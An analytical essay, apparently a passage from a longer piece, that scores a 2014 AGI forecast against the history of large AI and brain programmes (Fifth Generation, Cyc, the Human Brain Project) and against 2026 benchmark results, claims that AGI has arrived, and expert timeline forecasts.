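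The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof. If Ana is Rui's mother and Rui is Eva's father, a rule about grandmothers lets the program conclude that Ana is Eva's grandmother. The team began with the language Prolog but found that it could not run many processes at once. Ueda, one of the team's researchers, designed another logic language that could, and it became the basis for the project's parallel machines.

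The Fifth Generation project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The cost was nearly 17 times the $25 million Goertzel wanted, and averaged about $38 million a year.

The engineers more or less built what they had specified. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models of parallel machine, including one with 512 processors. Feigenbaum and the computer scientist Howard Shrobe later evaluated the project in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) and put the speed achieved at 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the planned range.

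But the team developed its applications only as demonstrations. Feigenbaum and Shrobe wrote that the computer manufacturers became disenchanted because customers had little they could use and the project depended on a programming language outside the mainstream. A 1992 New York Times story, which Watkins reprinted in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the industry had moved away from a path that had seemed sensible ten years earlier. The government was offering the software to anyone who wanted it.

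Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had supported the logic programming approach, thought the project had met its technological goals but had not shown that the approach was better than others. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, but more on the artificial conditions in which the team developed them. He thought the people who needed the applications should build them. OpenCog had almost the opposite problem, because paying customers had steered its programmers away from the parts an AGI needed most.

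One critic, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had predicted the outcome very well. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1984), he had little doubt that the engineers would succeed in making the parallel machines. He was much less hopeful about common sense, which he thought needed discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". On a visit to the project, he had asked who was working on common sense and been told "no-one".

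The Fifth Generation project met its technical milestones without getting much closer to its larger promise. It is a poor example of money failing to produce AGI, because its engineers hardly attempted the hardest part. A sponsor of OpenCog could likewise have paid for a faster AtomSpace and learned just as little about whether CogPrime would think. Muehlhauser also found that the excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems, which apply specialists' rules, rather than human-level AI.

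### Cyc

American companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Douglas Lenat began Cyc there in 1984 to give computers the common sense that McCarthy had found missing from the Japanese project. Lenat had also written Eurisko, the self-modifying program that one of Friedenbach's critics mentioned. He had come to believe that such programs stopped making useful discoveries because they knew too little about the world.

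He planned to have people enter everyday knowledge by hand for about ten years. He expected that Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading and asking questions. His staff wrote statements in a formal language, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. Given the fact that Ana was in Lisbon, Cyc could then infer that she was not in Porto. The staff divided the statements into contexts, so that "vampires exist" could be true in a novel but false in the real world.

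Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002 and, by later estimates, around $200 million over four decades. When the first ten years ended, Lenat's staff were still entering knowledge by hand. He moved Cyc into a company, Cycorp, which sold applications to businesses and government agencies. Cyc held tens of millions of statements by the time Lenat died in 2023, but his plan for reading to replace hand entry had never succeeded.

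Common sense involves much more knowledge than Lenat had allowed for, and a lot of it is hard to state. Most people can carry a full cup across a room, but few could write down how far it can tilt at each speed. More knowledge also made reasoning harder, since every new statement gave the program more combinations to search. Cycorp's programmers added over a thousand specialised reasoning methods to keep the searches manageable.

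Cyc is the closest of these cases to a funded OpenCog. Its methods shared one store of formal knowledge, as CogPrime's were meant to, and faced the same combinatorial explosion. Goertzel's design had two advantages in theory. His system would learn from experience, which would avoid much of the hand entry, and it used probabilities where Cyc mostly used strict logic.

Friedenbach's plan resembled Lenat's even more closely. Both men expected people to build a limited system up to a certain point, after which it would do most of the remaining work itself. Lenat expected to reach that point in ten years, and Friedenbach in two. Cyc's history shows that an experienced researcher with a large staff can badly misjudge how far away that point is, though it doesn't prove that no such point exists.

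### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, provides some evidence about Friedenbach's fallback argument that engineers could simulate a human brain in the 2030s or 2040s.

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, the first leader of the Human Brain Project, said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. The EU later chose the project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Researchers planned to combine measurements of cells and their connections in ever larger computer simulations, and to build tools for medical research and computers modelled on the brain.

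Other neuroscientists objected almost at once. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and management. Many thought a whole-brain simulation was premature. Mediators supported much of the criticism. The project changed its leadership in 2015 and put more effort into shared data and software.

The Human Brain Project received about €600 million, around two-thirds of it from the EU. Its researchers produced detailed brain atlases, two large brain-inspired computing systems and EBRAINS, an online platform for neuroscience, but they did not simulate a human brain. Markram's separate Swiss project, Blue Brain, published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

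A larger budget would have helped with computing, but the researchers also lacked most of the measurements needed to simulate a human brain. Nobody had mapped all of its connections or knew which details of its cells a simulation could safely leave out.

The Human Brain Project is only loosely comparable to OpenCog, because it did not set out to build an AGI and Goertzel did not want to copy the brain. The project's record still weakens the idea that brain simulation sets a reliable latest date for AGI. Friedenbach had estimated when computers would be fast enough, but had made no similar estimate for the biology.

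### What Apollo had that these programmes lacked

These three programmes do not establish a failure rate, because they are well known partly for having disappointed people. Choosing DeepMind and OpenAI as examples instead would give a much better impression of what ten years and a lot of money can do. But neither company depended on a single design chosen at the start, as Goertzel's project would have. OpenAI, for example, moved from game-playing programs to language models.

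Large programmes can also follow a plan and finish on time. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, a thousand times Goertzel's budget.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to answer Japan with an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. McCarthy objected that Apollo needed no new scientific discoveries and had a fairly precise plan all the way to the end, so its managers could push whatever was in the plan and cut everything else. He thought managing AI research this way would be "disastrous" because nobody could predict which research would turn out to matter.

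McCarthy slightly overstated how much NASA knew in advance, since the agency took over a year after Kennedy's speech to choose a landing method. But all the serious options relied on known physics. Engineers could calculate how much fuel each would need, whereas Goertzel could not calculate how much PLN would gain from MOSES.

NASA could also learn a lot from testing parts. Engineers gained confidence in an engine by running it for long enough on a test stand, and crews practised joining two spacecraft in Earth orbit before anyone tried it near the Moon. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers investigated the cause and redesigned the spacecraft, and NASA still met its deadline. If Goertzel was right that tests of single parts revealed little about CogPrime, a funded OpenCog would have lacked Apollo's main means of staying on schedule.

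Budget size does not explain the difference. The Human Brain Project had over 20 times the money Goertzel asked for, and the Fifth Generation engineers met their hardware target with far less than NASA had. The parts of these programmes that resembled Apollo mostly worked. More money for OpenCog would probably have bought the same kind of success, such as a distributed AtomSpace several years earlier.

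### Changed hardware and Kurzweil's fixed date

A defender of short forecasts can reply that old failures are weak evidence about new projects, because computers and methods have changed. Muehlhauser noted that funding had changed too, since AI had received very little investment for most of its history. He quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

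Language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without a ten-year effort like Cyc to write it down first. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from Cyc that computers would never acquire common sense.

The reply is weaker for OpenCog in 2014, because the system's main methods were still logic, evolutionary search and rules for directing attention. Faster hardware helps only a little when possibilities multiply at every step. If a program has ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

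Kurzweil, who extrapolates from computing power, has predicted for more than twenty years that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. Unlike Goertzel's early dates, this one has not moved, and the outcome of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor will help settle whether it was right.

A predicted date can stay the same and still have little evidence behind it. Muehlhauser gave hardware extrapolations very little weight, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. If computers double in power every two years, an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about 20 years. He added that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain long before he wrote, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could find its own energy and communicate with others to build a home.

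The middle of Friedenbach's range, Goertzel's latest estimate and Kurzweil's prediction all fall in 2029. One commenter in the 2014 thread expected experts' dates to converge once AGI was near, but these three may agree largely because they rest on the same argument. Friedenbach and Goertzel had both cited Kurzweil, and Muehlhauser suspected that hardware extrapolations like Kurzweil's had influenced many other experts too.

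## Whether AGI has arrived, and what forecasters expect in late 2026

Friedenbach's window for AGI runs from 2024 to 2034. In September 2026, just after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, two executives said that AGI was already here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people might come to see this as the period when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

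Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and OpenAI sells the model, so both men's companies gain if customers believe them. They could still be right, but neither named a test that an outsider could apply. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He cares whether a system can learn from people and adapt to their needs, regardless of whether it keeps what it learns in its weights or in written notes. He thought the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports a narrower claim by OpenAI's chief executive, who expected Astra to invent new things that matter and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

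The AGI Society, which runs the conference series where Goertzel surveyed researchers in 2009, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. None of these tests is generally accepted, and the evidence on Astra is patchy. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Other tests need a robot. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

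Astra's benchmark scores were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 72.6% on using ordinary computer programs and 57.9% on command-line tasks. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. A stronger internal model had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

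### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The best independent evidence on Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get a screen and controls but no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

People can solve all the games. The foundation had about 500 members of the public play them, and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. It uses these figures to judge whether an AI learns a game as efficiently as a person. Earlier models made almost no progress. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (ddxgz, 2026) gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

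ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for Astra, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only its notes | Model also keeps its hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

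The program that runs the test sends the model a long series of requests. In the standard set-up, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it when it gets long.

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost perfectly at every setting. This suggests that it could work out the games but often failed to write down what it would need later. Its notes were careful, though, and used a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented for objects, rules and planned moves.

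ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone, and uses that set-up to compare companies on equal terms. But the human players remembered their earlier moves and had no notepad, so the higher-scoring set-up is closer to how they played. The lower score is harder to reconcile with Brockman's claim that letting a model write things down goes "unreasonably far", because with notes alone the model got less than two-thirds of the full score.

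When Astra kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it still holds that view. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, whereas a manager or a scientist often has to decide what the goal should be. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's third test, and the foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. It designs each test to measure what AI still lacks, so it needs a new one whenever AI solves the last, though critics may call this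 moving the goalposts.

### Stricter standards

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard in a January 2026 interview at Davos, reprinted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He said an AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". It should be able to propose a breakthrough conjecture as well as solve one, produce a theory of physics comparable to general relativity, and found a new genre of art. He also wanted it to match the physical skill of athletes. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near this.

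No single person could meet Hassabis's standard for AGI. He argues that human brains have done each thing it requires, so a machine with the same general ability should be able to do them all too. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't meet the standard because people had posed the problems.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven are within reach of competent people:

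- follow the plot of a new film
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn a new video game within hours
- write a legal brief that cites only real cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay and make a Nobel-worthy discovery. The two men agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that did all seven easier ones would still need one of these three. A judge might accept one of the mathematical results of 2026 as the discovery, but models still make things up, which could be a problem in the easier tasks. Marcus referred to the ten tasks in his response to Huang's statement.

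The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

This standard is also demanding, because a model fails it if there is one occupation it can't automate. No model had met it by December 2026. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, calls the idea that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work "totally wrong" and says models still lack basic learning abilities (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

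A system could also match people's performance and still cost too much. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they tried and another $5 for each they completed, or just under $18 for a completed game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games. Even if it had covered all of them, it would have cost about $139 a game, nearly eight times what a person was paid to complete one.

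### Scoring the 2014 forecast

The verdict on Friedenbach's 10 to 20 years depends on which standard one applies.

| Standard for AGI | Position in December 2026 | The 2014 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: learns from people and adapts to their needs | Met, in his own judgement | Met |
| Friedenbach: can become good at a task, given suitable inputs and processing power | Models master new games, but later depend on notes to remember them | Arguably met |
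| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Shown for one set of games | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Bet runs to the end of 2027 | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats 90th-percentile professionals | Not met | Open |
| Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities | Not met | Open |

The forecast cannot fail by any of these standards before the end of 2034. The institute's standard probably fits Friedenbach's purpose best, because he worried that society would have too little time to react, and a machine that outperforms most professionals at their jobs would disrupt society far more than one that learns puzzle games. By that standard, his forecast will come true only if AI advances a great deal in the next eight years.

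### Current forecasts

Hassabis changed his date twice in 2026. In January he said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. At Stanford a few months later, he said "2030 plus or minus a year". In October he said two to three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). The middle of his range moved from 2033 to 2029 in nine months. His definition may also have become easier to meet, since Hunt mentions the full cognitive range of the human brain but not athletic skill.

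The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

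The expert panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, although news reports can easily make it sound like 2050. The panel gave a 20% chance that AGI won't happen this century, and multiplying its figure for each date by 0.8 gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These numbers are rough, because they combine the medians of separate questions. They also imply that the panel gave Friedenbach less than a 20% chance of being right by 2034.

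The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, dates from October 2023 and covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

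| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Before the end of 2034? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a slowdown | Yes |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Yes |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Yes |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) | No |
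| AI authors, October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 (50% chance) | No |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | No |

Legg's date of 2028 for minimal AGI and Goertzel's of 2029 also fall within Friedenbach's window. Most dates from people who build AI or follow it full-time do too, as expected given the selection bias among earlier forecasters. Erdil is an exception, since he works at Google DeepMind but gives a date more than ten years later than Hassabis's.

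### How much depends on wording

In the survey of AI authors, forecasts depended strongly on how the question was worded. The organisers asked some respondents when machines could do all tasks and others when machines could do all occupations. The tasks group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the occupations group by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain as a difference between two events. The occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have affected their answers, but the organisers don't know the cause.

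Forecasts of when machines would be able to do every task also varied with how the question was asked. The 50% point was 34 years away for respondents who were given a list of years and asked for probabilities, and 17 years away for those who were given probabilities and asked for years. That 17-year difference is nearly as large as the gap between Patel and the expert panel.

But most of that gap must come from how fast Patel and the panel expect AI to improve, because wording does not explain it well. Patel's milestone requires more skill, since the best expert in a field is better than the 90th-percentile professional, yet his date is about 20 years earlier. The panel's question added conditions about cost, public availability and agreement among the panel, which could delay the date by several years, but hardly by 20.

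The panel's median expert also expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview that May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, which would happen by around the end of October 2026 if each took 129 days, as in METR's recent trend. The median expert apparently expected the trend to slow a great deal.

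Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, disagree about the pace of AI progress even when they discuss the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both how likely AI was to become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in software. Even with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, a company could use better AI to get more out of both, which would produce still better AI. Ten years of progress might fit into six months if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, but the cycle gradually stops if improvements get harder to find. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to put much confidence in such a rapid acceleration. He still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game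 on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What changed people's minds in 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked people who publish their dates for AGI. Most moved their dates later during 2025, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date made it earlier. These swings suggest that forecasters react strongly to the latest models, so dates given in late 2026 may change too.

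The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then added a method that does not rely on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They estimate how many times as fast programmers work with AI, subtract one to get the gain, and assume that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought that programmers worked twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings,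 or about 21 months.

Other estimates of the present speed-up give other dates, all counted from August 2026:

| Present speed of programmers | Gain doubles every | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as fast (Anthropic staff's own estimate, April 2026) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| Twice as fast (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times as fast (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |

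The gain in the top row is 15 times as large as in the bottom row, but the dates are only two years apart. If doubling is steady, the starting point has little effect on the forecast, which depends almost entirely on whether the doubling continues. An automated coder would still be some way from AGI, and the project has to estimate separately how quickly it would lead to AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task.

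In August, the project judged that AI was advancing 70% to 90% as fast as in its 2027 scenario. It revised this estimate after METR's November report on Anthropic, taking the report's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

That is a large change to base on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic were progressing at anything from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. At 1.3 times, AI's 80% share of the acceleration would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were only now accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months about their own pace.

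Patel had more varied reasons. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites METR's report and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. But he was most impressed by progress in mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in the field, in about three years. AI researchers in the 2023 survey had expected solving such a problem to take more than ten years.

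The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof mostly as a means to understanding, while AI companies want a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. A system that tirelessly combines known ideas and tests the results could therefore help these companies enormously.

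Patel's argument is reasonable but limited. A computer can check a proof cheaply, whereas the only sure test of a new training method may be an expensive training run. The argument also supports his date for automated AI research better than his date for matching experts in every field, because the second date depends on the feedback loop that Erdil doubts.

### Why others kept later dates

The panel's forecast of 2050 predates most of this evidence, including Astra, the Navier–Stokes solution and METR's report on Anthropic. Its members had already become somewhat more impressed with AI since mid-2025. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance to society, where electricity is an 8, experts raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.9 to 8.1, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.5 to 7.9. Patel's estimate has also moved several years earlier since the spring.

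Marcus did have a clear reason to keep his forecast. He accepts the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos, agrees that AI was nowhere near it, and does not expect AGI this decade. Under that definition, a solved conjecture is weak evidence of AGI, so even the results that persuaded Patel did not require Marcus to change his forecast. He would have to change his mind if AI began to produce important theories of its own.

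Other sceptics accept that AI is speeding up research but doubt that the process will be self-reinforcing. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case. Naam, who also points to the short tasks in OpenAI's data, argues that each improvement in AI should produce a smaller increase in speed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, probably because new ideas are getting harder to find. If AI doubles the amount of research a company can do but the next advance takes twice as much research, the company moves no faster than before.

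This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company can be speeding up now and still run into diminishing returns later. METR also relied on Anthropic's private data and its internal measure of capability, so outsiders cannot easily check the size of the speed-up or whether it is growing from one model to the next. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date depends on the speed-up continuing to grow.
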